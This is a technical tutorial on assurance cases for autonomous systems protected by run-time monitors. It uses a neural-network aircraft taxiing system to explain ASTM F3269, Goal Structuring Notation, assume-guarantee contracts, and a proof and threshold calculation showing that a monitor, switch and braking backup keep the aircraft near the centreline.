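# Assurance cases for autonomous systems with run-time monitors: building, checking and judging the argument

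## Run-time assurance and assurance cases: what the reader needs to know

Run-time assurance is a way to build a safe autonomous system when one of its components is too complex to verify fully. That component, often a neural network, runs the system in normal conditions. Engineers add simpler parts that they can verify: a monitor that detects approaching danger, a backup function that can keep the system safe, and a switch that transfers control between the complex component and the backup. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated environment. For example, it can argue that a run-time assurance design works. Much of the published work concerns aircraft. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, demonstrated run-time assurance on an aircraft that uses a camera to guide its taxiing.

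### Why a neural network fails conventional software assurance

Developers of commercial aircraft software follow guidelines called DO-178C. They have to show that the software does what its requirements state and give grounds for confidence that it does nothing else. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, sums up the second duty as showing that there are "no surprises".

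That duty is hard to meet because nobody can write a test for a function that nobody thought of. DO-178C addresses it indirectly. Developers refine the requirements until they are precise enough to code from, and they record which requirement each piece of code serves (traceability). They write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Suppose a door controller contains a line that unlocks the door on the 29th of each month. No requirement mentions the 29th, so probably no test triggers the line, and the coverage measurement then shows that it never ran. Somebody has to find out whether the developers forgot a test or a requirement, or whether the line should not be there.

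The most critical software is held to a strict measure of test coverage, modified condition/decision coverage. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, lists its main requirements: the tests must invoke every entry and exit point and produce every possible outcome of each decision in the code and of each condition within a decision.

The code that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this layer by layer. A developer can easily trace that code to requirements, but a reviewer learns almost nothing from this because the network's behaviour depends on the weights. An optimisation procedure set the weights from example data, so no engineer can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

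Coverage is of little use for a related reason. Every input goes through the same multiplications, so a handful of images will exercise nearly all of the code. Two networks of identical design will get much the same score even if one is trained well and the other badly. Researchers have proposed a substitute, neuron coverage, which requires the test inputs to activate every neuron at least once across the whole set. Goodloe says this is not difficult to achieve, "but not very meaningful either". A network has no equivalent of the line about the 29th, because the same weights produce both its intended and its unintended behaviour.

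Goodloe attributes both failures to the lack of an "actionable specification", a statement of what the software should do that is precise enough to check. For an ordinary program *S*, it has the form "if condition ψ holds and *S* runs, then *S* finishes in a state where φ holds". The makers of a bird classifier may have gigabytes of photographs, but they cannot write down the φ that defines a hummingbird.

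Formal proof runs into the same wall. One of the few properties that researchers can state exactly for a network *N* is local robustness at an input *x*₀:

$$\forall x.\ \|x - x_0\| \le \delta \Rightarrow N(x) = N(x_0)$$

In words, no input within distance δ of *x*₀ changes the network's answer. When Goodloe wrote, tools could prove this for small networks but struggled with larger ones. Even a complete proof would show only that the answer is stable near *x*₀, not that it is correct. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for machine-learning components and no agreed way to demonstrate their assurance. They knew of one claim to have determined such rates for an aviation application, but its authors had withheld the details of the method from the public.

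Goodloe avoids the problem by specifying limits on the aircraft's behaviour instead of specifying the network. Engineers can often state what the aircraft must never do even when they cannot state what the network should compute, and run-time assurance depends on that difference. During flight, a program can easily check whether an aircraft is inside its geofence, the boundary it must not cross, but it cannot check whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat.

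### Complex function, monitor, switch, backup

The complex function, which nobody can verify to the required level, has control most of the time. The monitor measures how near the system is to leaving its safe set, the states in which it violates no safety requirement. When the measured value reaches the trip threshold, the switch must hand control to the backup function. The backup is simpler and usually worse at the job, and may do no more than stop the vehicle. The threshold has to lie some way inside the safe set because detecting, switching and recovering take time.

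The industry standard for this design is ASTM International's F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), uses different names for some of the parts, such as "recovery function" for the backup and "safety monitor trigger threshold" for the trip threshold. It places the decision in the monitor, and the switch only carries it out. It also adds a trusted input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor or the backup uses them. This check should block a compass heading of 412 degrees, for example.

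A run of the system can then go one of four ways. The complex function may stay within the threshold throughout. It may cross the threshold, in which case the backup takes over, brings the system back and returns control. The backup may keep the system safe but never be able to return control. Or the backup may fail to keep the system inside the safe set, which means the whole architecture has failed.

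Run-time assurance combines a separate monitor with a backup. Fenn and colleagues explain that older aircraft designs already had each of these separately. In one design, a monitor can cut off a bad output but nothing replaces it, so the design suits functions whose loss does little harm. In another, a backup is available, but the main component has to detect its own failure and signal the backup to take over. Fenn and colleagues found limited evidence that machine-learning components can diagnose themselves in this way.

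Run-time assurance lets engineers shift their verification effort from the complex function to the monitor, the switch and the backup. Civil aviation grades functions from A to E by how critical they are, with A the most demanding. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues state that if the complex function's job calls for level A, the monitor, the switch and the backup must all reach level A, but the complex function need not. This helps only if the trusted parts are easier to verify, and Cofer's own presentation of the architecture lists the possibility that they aren't as a potential problem. Fenn and colleagues similarly worry that every extra check to cover a weak spot in the complex function makes the monitor more complicated and harder to verify. The approach looks sound for a geofence, but for a danger that only good perception can detect, such as a person half hidden behind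 a truck, the monitor may need much the same unverifiable machinery as the component it monitors.

A design also protects the system only where both the monitoring and the backup work. ASTM turns this into a calculation. For each backup function *i*, the designer finds the set of operating points at which analysis done in advance can show that it keeps the system safe, written $D_{RF_i}$. For each monitor *j*, the designer finds the points at which it can detect misbehaviour, $D_{M_j}$. The coverage of the architecture is

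$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

Suppose a vehicle's only monitor works at speeds up to 60 km/h, but its only backup can stop it safely from at most 40 km/h. The architecture then covers speeds up to 40 km/h, and the designer must either keep the vehicle from exceeding that speed or build a better backup.

The complex function can be a person rather than a computer. The US Air Force has fielded an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on its F-16s, and in ASTM's account of such systems the complex function is the pilot. A licensed pilot can still become disoriented or black out. The system intervenes only when impact is imminent, giving control to an autopilot that pulls the aircraft clear and then returning control to the pilot.

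### From Simplex to F3269

The pattern was first developed for a different problem. Control engineers in the 1990s wanted to install new software on a running system without endangering the system if the new version failed. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described a technology for this from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) presented the general idea of a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes such a system as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of the other.

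Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise F3269, trace the later steps. A 2013 study for the Air Force Research Laboratory used the name "run time assurance" for this framework and gave a mathematical basis for computing the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Work published in 2015 extended the pattern to several backup functions and several layers of control, and included a safety argument for certification. A 2016 paper on autopilots for small aircraft added that engineers need not treat the complex function as a complete black box, so they can still use whatever verification it has already had.

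ASTM issued the first edition of F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, in 2017. It issued the second edition in November 2021 and still listed it as active in March 2026.

The 2021 revision of ASTM F3269 was thorough. It removed "flight" and "unmanned" from the title and extended the text to allow for crewed aircraft and ground systems. The 2017 version defined a complex function as software whose behaviour is hard to predict. The definition now covers any hardware or software function that has not been through accepted design assurance, so even a simple bought-in part counts if it lacks the paperwork. The monitor, which previously tracked the aircraft's state, may now also check the complex function's output directly. The revision also added the coverage calculation. The standard cannot provide regulatory approval. ASTM noted in 2021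 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions, and it offered F3269 as a practice that authorities might come to accept. Applicants therefore still need an assurance case to persuade the regulator.

### What an assurance case is

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into a claim that states the property, evidence about the system, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Guidelines leave out the argument. DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit account of why meeting them all should make anyone confident. Rushby suspects that the committee had a sound argument in mind, and he and others have tried to reconstruct parts of it. The missing argument does little harm as long as new software resembles old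 software, because decades of safe flight support the method, but a component unlike anything in that record needs an explicit argument.

The argument in an assurance case will fall short of proof, because a claim such as "the aircraft stays on the taxiway" depends on weather, wear and human conduct as well as on logic. Most steps give strong reasons but leave some doubt. The case sets out each step in writing so that a sceptical reader can find the weak ones.

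### Reading an argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Most such arguments run to many pages, and their structure is hard to see in prose. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws the argument as a diagram. It dates from work at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its reference document is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC).

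The table uses invented numbers to set out a small argument about a delivery drone on a test field. A learned pilot flies the drone, a monitor tracks its distance from the edge of the field, and the backup function lands it.

| Node | Element and shape | Text | Hangs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal: rectangle | The drone stays inside the test field. | (top) |
| C1 | Context: rounded rectangle | Survey drawing of the test field | G1 |
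| S1 | Strategy: parallelogram | Argument over detecting the edge and landing short of it | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption: oval marked A | The wind stays below 10 metres per second. | S1 |
| J1 | Justification: oval marked J | The drone has no other way to leave the field than across its edge. | S1 |
| G2 | Goal: rectangle | The monitor trips while the drone is at least 30 metres from the edge. | S1 |
| Sn1 | Solution: circle | Flight-test report on approaches to the edge | G2 |
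| G3 | Undeveloped goal: rectangle with a hollow diamond beneath | The backup function lands the drone within 30 metres of taking control. | S1 |

A goal is a claim, so its text must be a full sentence that could be true or false. G1 is the top claim. The strategy S1 describes how the claims below it are meant to establish G1 together. A solution is a reference to an item of evidence, so its text is a noun phrase rather than a claim. G2 is a leaf claim, meaning that evidence supports it directly. The diamond under G3 marks a claim that has deliberately not been supported yet.

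Those five nodes form the argument, and lines with solid arrowheads connect them. The other three nodes, attached by lines with hollow arrowheads, give its context, an assumption and a justification. C1 identifies the field. A1 states a wind limit that is assumed without support, so the argument does not hold in a stronger wind. J1 gives the reason for choosing this strategy. Context and assumptions apply to the node they are attached to and everything beneath it, so G3 does not need to repeat the wind limit. A justification applies only to the node it is attached to. The links must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

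The diagram follows every rule of the notation, but the argument is bad because no claim covers the switch. G2 ends when the monitor trips, and G3 begins when the backup takes control. The switch has to act between those moments, while the drone keeps flying towards the edge. SCSC acknowledges that GSN documents an argument but does not establish that the argument is true. The layout does give a reviewer a fair chance of seeing the gap.

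Rushby complained in 2015 that the exact meaning of GSN's context and assumption nodes was unsettled, so two readers might interpret the same diagram differently. The scope rules in the 2021 standard resolve part of this ambiguity, but a person must still check that nothing under G1 contradicts the survey drawing. The main alternative to GSN is Claims-Arguments-Evidence, from the consultancy Adelard. It differs mostly in its shapes and arrow direction, and it gives more room to the written justification of each step.

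### Models and contracts

An argument about a monitor and a switch depends on how components connect, and an ordinary block diagram is too vague to support it. The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) is a standard language for describing such a design precisely. An AADL model lists the system's software components (processes and threads) and hardware components (processors, buses, sensors, actuators). It gives each component typed ports through which data enter and leave, specifies which ports connect, and records properties such as how often a thread runs and on which processor. A program can then check the model, for instance to determine whether any connection leads from the learned pilot to the motors without passing through the switch. RESOLUTE is one tool that runs such checks, and it builds an assurance case from the model.

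Connections alone leave open what each component does. An assume-guarantee contract fills that in: it is a formal statement of what a component guarantees, provided its inputs meet stated assumptions. The form resembles Goodloe's ψ and φ, except that a controller never finishes, so its guarantee has to hold at every step. ASTM requires that the output come only from the function that the monitor has selected, and for a switch with a single backup that becomes one line:

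`assume: backup_cmd is valid; guarantee: output = (if tripped then backup_cmd else complex_cmd)`

A component's contract has to guarantee what other components assume about it. For example, the switch assumes a valid backup command, so the backup function has to guarantee one. AGREE, a model checker for AADL, checks whether all the contracts together imply the contract of the whole system. The complex function's contract can be almost empty, with no guarantee that its commands are sensible. If the system's safety property still follows from the contracts, it follows whatever the neural network does.

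### Three meanings of "correct"

An engineer who calls such an architecture correct may mean that it is the right architecture, that its model is consistent, or that the built system matches the model, and each of these claims requires separate evidence.

The drone's architecture is right if the drone would be safe with every part working exactly as designed. Landing at once is a good response over grass but a terrible one over a motorway, even if the software is flawless. Experience suggests that the trouble lies in what systems are designed to do. Rushby reported in 2015 that investigators had traced some serious airplane incidents to faulty requirements, but none to software that departed from its requirements. The ways to find such faults are hazard analysis, simulation and argument among people who know the operation.

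Whether contracts are consistent is a matter of logic, so a model checker can test it. If the landing function assumes ten altitude readings a second and the altimeter guarantees only one, the model checker will find the mismatch. It will not show that landing on a motorway is the wrong thing to do, because the model does not include the motorway.

Whether the model matches the machine depends on the hardware, the compiled code and the people who handle them. Cofer and his colleagues narrowed the gap between model and machine for two trusted components of their taxiing system by generating them from formal specifications, with a proof that the result was correct. Such a proof does not cover the wiring. If a technician runs a debugging cable from the learned pilot's computer straight to the drone's motors, the cable is a bypass, a path by which the complex function can affect the system without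 going through the switch. Every theorem about the model remains true, but the model does not include the cable, so the theorems may not hold for the drone.

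## Stating the top claim and dividing it into claims that can be shown

Engineers write the top claim of an assurance case first, because it determines what the rest of the argument has to show. They divide it into smaller claims until a test report, a proof or an inspection can support each one directly. Taxiing is a good practice example because it is simple to describe, and engineers have built real systems that do it with a neural network and published some of the results.

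### The taxiing demonstration

Boeing's Deep Taxi platform guides an aircraft's steering on the ground using a neural network that estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images. Collins Aerospace built a run-time assurance architecture on this platform with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. The US defence research agency DARPA supported the work under its Assured Autonomy programme. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), published at the NASA Formal Methods Symposium, describes the work.

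Cofer, who led the Collins team, lists two safety requirements: the network must not cause the aircraft to leave the runway or taxiway, and the aircraft should not stop on the runway unnecessarily. These requirements conflict, because a system that braked at any uncertainty would keep the aircraft on the pavement but leave it stopped where others need to land.

The network is the complex function. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline using satellite positioning, conventional computer vision and inertial sensing, and a fourth checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data. A monitor selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then acts as the switch, either letting the aircraft continue or using the backup function, braking, to slow or halt it.

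The team wrote its assurance argument in RESOLUTE. Cofer's outline of the argument has four branches:

- the run-time assurance architecture itself;
- the use of several different monitors, and the selection among them;
- the correctness of the monitor selector and the contingency manager, the two components that the team generated with a proof;
- the contingency actions, which should keep stops to a minimum while a monitor is available.

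To test the arrangement, the team deliberately trained networks poorly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. In the run with monitoring, a monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. They trained another only on afternoon images and used it to taxi the aircraft at noon. In that test, the system slowed or stopped the aircraft when it predicted too large an offset from the centreline.

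Those runs show that the monitors can catch a realistic defect, but not how often they do. Neither Cofer's slides nor the paper's abstract gives a failure rate for dangerous drifts that the monitors missed or for unnecessary stops.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports failure rates for TaxiNet, a Boeing taxiing network, with no monitor to intervene. TaxiNet comes from the same DARPA programme as the network that Collins used, but is not necessarily the same network. It was tested in more than 4,000 simulated runs of 30 seconds each, with varied weather and times of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres to one side of the centreline and pointed up to 30 degrees away from it. It had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in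 9.1%.

When Fremont and colleagues replayed the failures with the true position in place of the network's estimate, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors caused all of the failures. The estimates were wrong when the aircraft cast a shadow on clear afternoons, and the aircraft veered off where another runway crossed. Retraining on more varied images cut the share of runs that left the runway to 3.9%, and to 0.6% with a more even sampling of conditions, but even the second version handled the crossing badly. The starting positions were harsh, so these are not the rates to expect at an airport, but they make it hard to believe that a safety claim could rest on the network alone.

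Both lines of work continued. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents run-time assurance for collision avoidance, again tried with an intentionally defective network. Cofer expects networks that interpret images to remain a challenge wherever aviation demands the highest levels of assurance. Boeing has demonstrated automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (Warwick, *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*).

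### The six-step method

The GSN standard from SCSC includes a procedure for building an argument from the top down, which Tim Kelly set out in his doctoral thesis:

1. Identify the goals.
2. Define the basis on which the goals are stated: which system, which place, what the terms mean.
3. Identify a strategy for supporting them.
4. Define the basis of the strategy, including any assumptions it needs and the reason for choosing it.
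5. Elaborate the strategy by writing out the claims it calls for, then return to step 1 with each of them.
6. Where evidence can support a claim directly, cite the evidence.

SCSC illustrates the steps with a fictional factory press. The top claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a named plant, and context nodes point to the press's design, its operation and the plant. One strategy divides the argument across all identified hazards. This leads to a claim about the hazard of operators trapping their hands in the drive machinery, and then to a claim that a safety cage surrounds the belts. Branches can reach evidence at different depths, so an inspection report already supports the claim about the cage, while a neighbouring claim, that the press halts if somebody tampers with the cage, still needs more argument.

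People tend to skip step 4. SCSC compares a strategy to the note that a mathematician writes between two lines of working, and gives this example:

$$3xy^3 + 2x^2y^2 + 5xy = 17y \quad\text{(divide both sides by } y\text{)}\quad 3xy^2 + 2x^2y + 5x = 17$$

The step explained in the note is valid only if *y* is not zero. If *y* is zero, the first equation holds for every *x*, but the second does not. The standard's example omits that condition, which belongs in an assumption node attached to the strategy.

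### Wording the top claim

Before writing the top claim, the engineers have to define the system's boundary, the hazard they are arguing about and where the system will operate. A failure outside the boundary does not count as a failure of the system. If the brakes are outside it, for instance, an argument that relies on braking has to assume that they work.

A hazard is a state that can lead to an accident, and it is usually better to make the claim about the hazard than about the accident. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) also uses autonomous taxiing as its example. The accident is a lateral overrun, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway, and the hazard is that the aircraft exceeds its allowed sideways offset from the centreline. The many possible causes of this hazard include a controller that steers away from the centreline when it should not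 and markings that the camera cannot see. Engineers can measure the offset during any run, including runs without an accident.

The operating conditions need the same care. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) lists night, rain, low visibility and crosswinds among the situations that an autonomous taxiing system must handle. It also counts overshooting the end of the runway as an excursion, so a claim about sideways offset does not cover every excursion.

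Here is a top claim of the kind that turns up in first drafts:

> The AI-based taxiing system has been shown to be safe and robust under normal operating conditions.

This claim would be hard to prove false. "Has been shown" describes the documentation rather than the aircraft. "Safe" includes fires and collisions, which the argument below it does not cover, and nobody can say what observation would count against "robust". "Normal" is the worst word, because whenever the aircraft runs off the taxiway, somebody can decide that the conditions were not normal. The claim also leaves open whether the monitor and the brakes are part of the system.

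A repaired version, for an invented aircraft modelled on the Collins demonstration, would be:

> While the taxiing system has control, on the taxiways listed in C1 and in the conditions listed in C2, the point midway between the aircraft's main wheels stays within 10 metres of the taxiway centreline.

C1 is an airport chart. C2 is a list of permitted surfaces, winds, light levels and speeds, with a top speed of 10 metres per second. A third context node, C3, lists the system's parts: the camera, network, monitor, switch, steering and brakes. These and all later figures for this aircraft are invented for illustration. One surveyed track that strays 10.1 metres from the line in permitted conditions would refute the claim.

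*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) contains a claim of the same form. Its property AssuredTaxi requires $|\mathrm{CTE}_a| < 2$ metres, where CTE is cross-track error, the sideways offset from the centreline, and the subscript *a* means "actual". The subscript is essential because a network that has lost track of the centreline may well estimate an offset of zero, and a claim about the estimate would then be true while the aircraft rolled onto the grass. The paper treats obstacles on the runway as a separate property. The repaired claim also leaves them out, so an aircraft could satisfy it and still hit a fuel truck. This is acceptable as long as another argument covers obstacles and nobody shortens the claim to "the aircraft taxis safely" on the cover page.

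SCSC is less strict and accepts a top claim that a system is safe without a definition of "safe", reasoning that the argument underneath supplies one. This suits a press, whose hazards are well known. For a new kind of system, however, any hazard the argument overlooks is also left out of the meaning of "safe", so the top claim looks as well supported as before. With a measurable claim, an overlooked cause of drifting can still show up as an offset of more than 10 metres.

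### A strategy that rests on a proof

One strategy, which SCSC uses as an illustration, is to argue that a system is safe because each of its sub-systems is safe. This fails for run-time assurance because one of the sub-systems is the complex function, which nobody can show is safe. It can also leave gaps between sub-systems, as in the delivery drone's argument, where no claim covered the switch.

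A better strategy is to prove the top claim from a set of premises and then make each premise a claim in the assurance case. If the proof is valid, anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the top claim, so the division leaves nothing out.

The proof needs a few definitions. A state of the system includes the aircraft's position, heading and speed.

- The safe set *S* contains every state in which the aircraft is within 10 metres of the centreline.
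- The recoverable set *R* contains every state from which the backup function, once it has control, keeps the system in *S* from then on. Every state in *R* is also in *S*. The reverse is not true: an aircraft 9.9 metres out and rolling fast towards the edge is still in *S*, but no brakes will stop it in time.
- *T* is the longest time between two readings by the monitor, and *d* is the longest time between a reading that trips and the moment at which the backup has effective control. The total delay is *D* = *T* + *d*.
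- Reach(*x*, *t*) is the set of all states that the system could get into within *t* seconds from state *x*, whatever commands it receives.

The switching condition says when the complex function may keep control. After each reading, the switch must hand over to the backup unless

$$\mathrm{Reach}(x, D) \subseteq R \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ that is consistent with the reading.}$$

The words "consistent with the reading" allow for measurement error, since an aircraft that appears to be 4 metres out may really be at 3 or 5. At the start, too, the complex function may take control only from a state that satisfies Reach(*x*, *D*) ⊆ *R*. To keep the proof short, suppose that the backup never returns control.

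The proof is by induction over the monitor's readings. For each reading *n*, the statement to prove is that if no earlier reading has tripped, the system has been in *R* up to then and will stay in *R* for at least *d* more seconds.

At the start, the system is certain to stay in *R* for *D* seconds. The first reading comes at most *T* seconds later, so at least *d* of those seconds remain.

*From one reading to the next.* Suppose the statement holds at reading *n*, and the reading does not trip. By the switching condition, the system will stay in *R* for *D* seconds from that reading. Reading *n* + 1 comes at most *T* seconds later. At least *d* seconds then remain, so the statement holds at reading *n* + 1 too.

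*When a reading trips.* The system stays in *R* for another *d* seconds, and within that time the backup takes control. It takes over in a recoverable state, so by the definition of *R* it keeps the system in *S* from then on. If no reading ever trips, the system stays in *R* throughout, and *R* lies inside *S*. Either way the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centreline. ∎

The conclusion holds whatever the network does, even if an attacker controls it, because Reach already allows for every command it could give.

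### How far out the trip threshold can be

A monitor on an aircraft will probably compare one number with a threshold, if it can, rather than compute sets of reachable states. On the invented aircraft, the monitor's estimate of the offset can be wrong by up to 1.5 metres, and the aircraft can drift sideways at up to 1 metre per second. The total delay *D* is 0.5 seconds. Once the backup has control, the aircraft may drift another 2 metres before it stops.

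The calculation works inwards from the limit. Since stopping can use up 2 metres, every state within 8 metres of the centreline is recoverable. (An aircraft that has almost stopped at 9.5 metres is recoverable too, but a simple threshold makes no use of that.) During the delay the aircraft can drift 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 metres, so its true offset must be at most 7.5 metres at any reading that does not trip. The estimate may be 1.5 metres too low, so the trip threshold can be at most

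$$10 - 1.5 - 0.5 - 2 = 6.0 \text{ metres.}$$

In the worst case, the monitor reads just under 6.0 metres when the aircraft is actually at 7.5. The aircraft reaches 8.0 metres by the time the backup has control, and it stops at 10.0. This leaves no margin, so a careful team would set the threshold lower.

The monitor's threshold must also be high enough to avoid needless stops. Suppose the network normally keeps the aircraft within 2 metres of the line, as AssuredTaxi requires. The monitor's reading can then reach 3.5 metres on a perfectly good run, so a threshold at or below that will sometimes stop the aircraft unnecessarily. A threshold above 3.5 metres and up to 6.0 metres is safe and avoids these stops. A larger estimation error narrows this range from both ends. With an error of 3 metres, the highest safe threshold would be 4.5 metres, but ordinary taxiing could produce readings of 5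 metres. The range disappears once the error reaches 2.75 metres, and from that point a better monitor would help more than a better network.

The most doubtful of the four figures is the sideways drift. At a taxiing speed of 10 metres per second, drifting sideways at 1 metre per second means pointing about 6 degrees away from the centreline. A faulty network could steer more sharply than that. At 30 degrees, the largest starting angle in the TaxiNet tests, an aircraft taxiing at the same speed would drift at 5 metres per second. It would move 2.5 metres sideways during the delay alone, and would presumably need more than 2 metres to stop. So a trusted component has to limit the steering or the speed, or the monitor has to measure heading as well as offset. Otherwise the proof can't use the figure of 1 metre per second, because that figure describes how a good network usually drives and the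 proof can't assume the network is good.

### The premises become claims

Each premise of the proof now becomes a claim for the invented aircraft.

| Claim | What the proof needs | For the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | If a reading does not trip, the system is certain to stay recoverable for the total delay. | The monitor's estimate is within 1.5 m of the true offset, and every reading of 6.0 m or more trips. |
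| Switching | The backup gets control within the delay and keeps it. | The wait for a reading and the handover take at most 0.5 s together, and control does not return to the network. |
| Backup | From every state counted as recoverable, the backup keeps the system in the safe set. | From any offset up to 8 m, braking stops the aircraft within 2 m of further drift. |
| Architecture | The complex function acts only through the switch, cannot disturb the trusted parts, and first gets control in a state that meets the switching condition. | The network has no bypass to the steering or the brakes, and the system engages only at a reading below 6.0 m. |
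| Environment | The limits behind the calculation hold in all permitted conditions. | On the permitted surfaces and in the permitted winds, sideways drift stays at or below 1 m/s whatever the network commands. |

In GSN, the strategy node would read "argument over the premises of the induction proof", and the proof would be its justification. The five claims would be the goals beneath the strategy.

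The claim in the backup row, that the backup keeps the system safe from every state in *R*, is true by definition, so a careless author could accept it without examining the brakes. The team needs evidence that the states it has counted as recoverable really are recoverable. On wet pavement, for example, the true figure might be 7 metres where the calculation used 8.

Cofer's four branches divide the argument differently. The branch on diverse monitors belongs to detection, and the branch on the selector and contingency manager covers parts of detection and switching. The branch on contingency actions is about minimizing stops, which supports the second Collins requirement but is not a premise of the safety proof. None of the four headings concerns braking distance or weather. Claims about these may well appear lower in the argument, and a reviewer using the table would know to look for them.

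Evidence seldom supports the word "never", but the table still helps when the claims are only very probable. If the top claim is false, at least one of the five must be false. So the probability that the top claim fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. If each claim has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing in an hour of taxiing, the aircraft's chance of exceeding its limit in that hour is at most five in a million. The weakest claim dominates the sum, so proving that the switch is perfect adds little assurance if the monitor misjudges the aircraft's position once a day.

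### The same reasoning in SOTER and in NASA's framework

Researchers have published general versions of this proof, which are useful for checking the list of premises. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) present SOTER, a programming framework for robots, and try it on a drone that patrols a city. In their experiments, a standard low-level flight controller overshot its path at speed and hit obstacles. SOTER puts such a controller in a module with a certified safe controller and a decision module that switches between them.

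The decision module runs every Δ seconds. It switches to the safe controller if any sequence of commands could take the robot out of the region $\phi_{safe}$ within 2Δ seconds. This 2Δ is the total delay *D*, because up to Δ seconds may pass before the next check and up to Δ more before the safe controller acts.

The name $\phi_{safe}$ can mislead. One of the framework's conditions is that the safe controller, started anywhere in $\phi_{safe}$, never leaves it:

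$$\mathrm{Reach}(\phi_{safe}, N_{sc}, \infty) \subseteq \phi_{safe}$$

where $N_{sc}$ is the safe controller. So $\phi_{safe}$ corresponds to the recoverable set. An engineer who entered "within 10 metres of the centreline" would break the condition, since an aircraft at 9.9 metres and rolling outwards will cross the line whatever the brakes do. The theorem would then no longer apply, although the program might look perfectly sensible.

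SOTER also allows the safe controller to give control back, which the taxiing proof ruled out for brevity. The safe controller can do this only inside a smaller region, $\phi_{safer}$, from which no sequence of commands can take the robot out of $\phi_{safe}$ within 2Δ seconds. The taxiing proof places the same condition on the start, so the induction begins again each time control is returned. A further condition guarantees that the robot eventually gets back to $\phi_{safer}$. Desai and colleagues point out that their safety theorem does not need this condition, since without it the robot might stay under the safe controller forever but would still be safe.

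SOTER's case study leaves two rows of the table as assumptions. Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's position sensing is accurate within bounds, and they leave out wind. This is reasonable for a theorem about switching, but in an assurance case these assumptions are the detection and environment claims, which may well need the most work.

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, went further in one respect and had a computer check the reasoning. Their group at NASA wrote the architecture as a small program in PVS, a system for machine-checked proofs:

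$$\big((?M;\ m_{\tau,M}(\alpha)) \cup (?\neg M;\ \beta)\big)^*$$

Here α is the complex function together with the vehicle it drives, and β is the same vehicle under the backup. *M* is the condition the monitor checks, and $m_{\tau,M}(\alpha)$ is α running with *M* checked at least every τ seconds. The star means "repeat any number of times". The full expression describes a system that runs the complex function under monitoring while *M* holds and runs the backup when *M* fails.

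To prove that this program always keeps a safety property *S* true, an engineer supplies a "switch property" *G* and proves three smaller statements:

- At the start, *S* holds, and so does either *M* or *G*.
- From any safe state, every monitored run of the complex function ends with *S* true and with either *M* or *G* true.
- From any state where *G* holds, the backup keeps *S* true however often it runs.

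*G* serves as the recoverable set, since it describes what must be true at the handover for the backup to succeed. In the paper's example, a vehicle must stop short of a wall. A black-box controller can accelerate it at up to *A*, and the backup brakes at *A*. *G* requires the vehicle to be at most halfway from the start to its stopping limit and moving no faster than √(*A* × distance from the start to the limit). With invented figures of 100 metres for the distance and 4 metres per second squared for *A*, the vehicle can be at most 50 metres along and moving at no more than 20 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes 50 metres, so a vehicle at both maximums stops exactly at the limit.

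Slagel and colleagues report that attempting a proof of the example was crucial to finding how long the monitor could wait between checks. They had to count the distance the vehicle covers between checks, just as the taxiing calculation counts the 0.5 metres of drift. Their model is simpler than the taxiing example in other ways, because the braking monitor checks the vehicle's exact position and speed, and the backup takes over as soon as the check fails. An engineer who used the framework for the taxiing aircraft would have to add the 1.5-metre estimation error and the handover time to the model.

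### Dividing down to the evidence

None of the five claims is yet a leaf claim. Detection, for example, combines a statement about accuracy with a statement about what the monitor does with its estimate, and no single test covers both. The engineers go round the six steps again and divide it into two:

- In the permitted conditions, the monitor's estimate is within 1.5 metres of the true offset.
- The monitor trips at every reading of 6.0 metres or more.

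Trials against a surveyed track can support the accuracy claim, and a proof about the monitor's code can support the other claim, which doesn't depend on weather or cameras. Dividing should stop at about this point. SCSC advises that the claim directly above a piece of evidence should be exactly what that evidence establishes, and that the citation should point to the relevant section rather than a whole report. If the lowest claim is "the monitor is accurate" and the evidence cited is a 300-page trials report, the reader has to work out what exactly is being claimed and which parts of the report support it.

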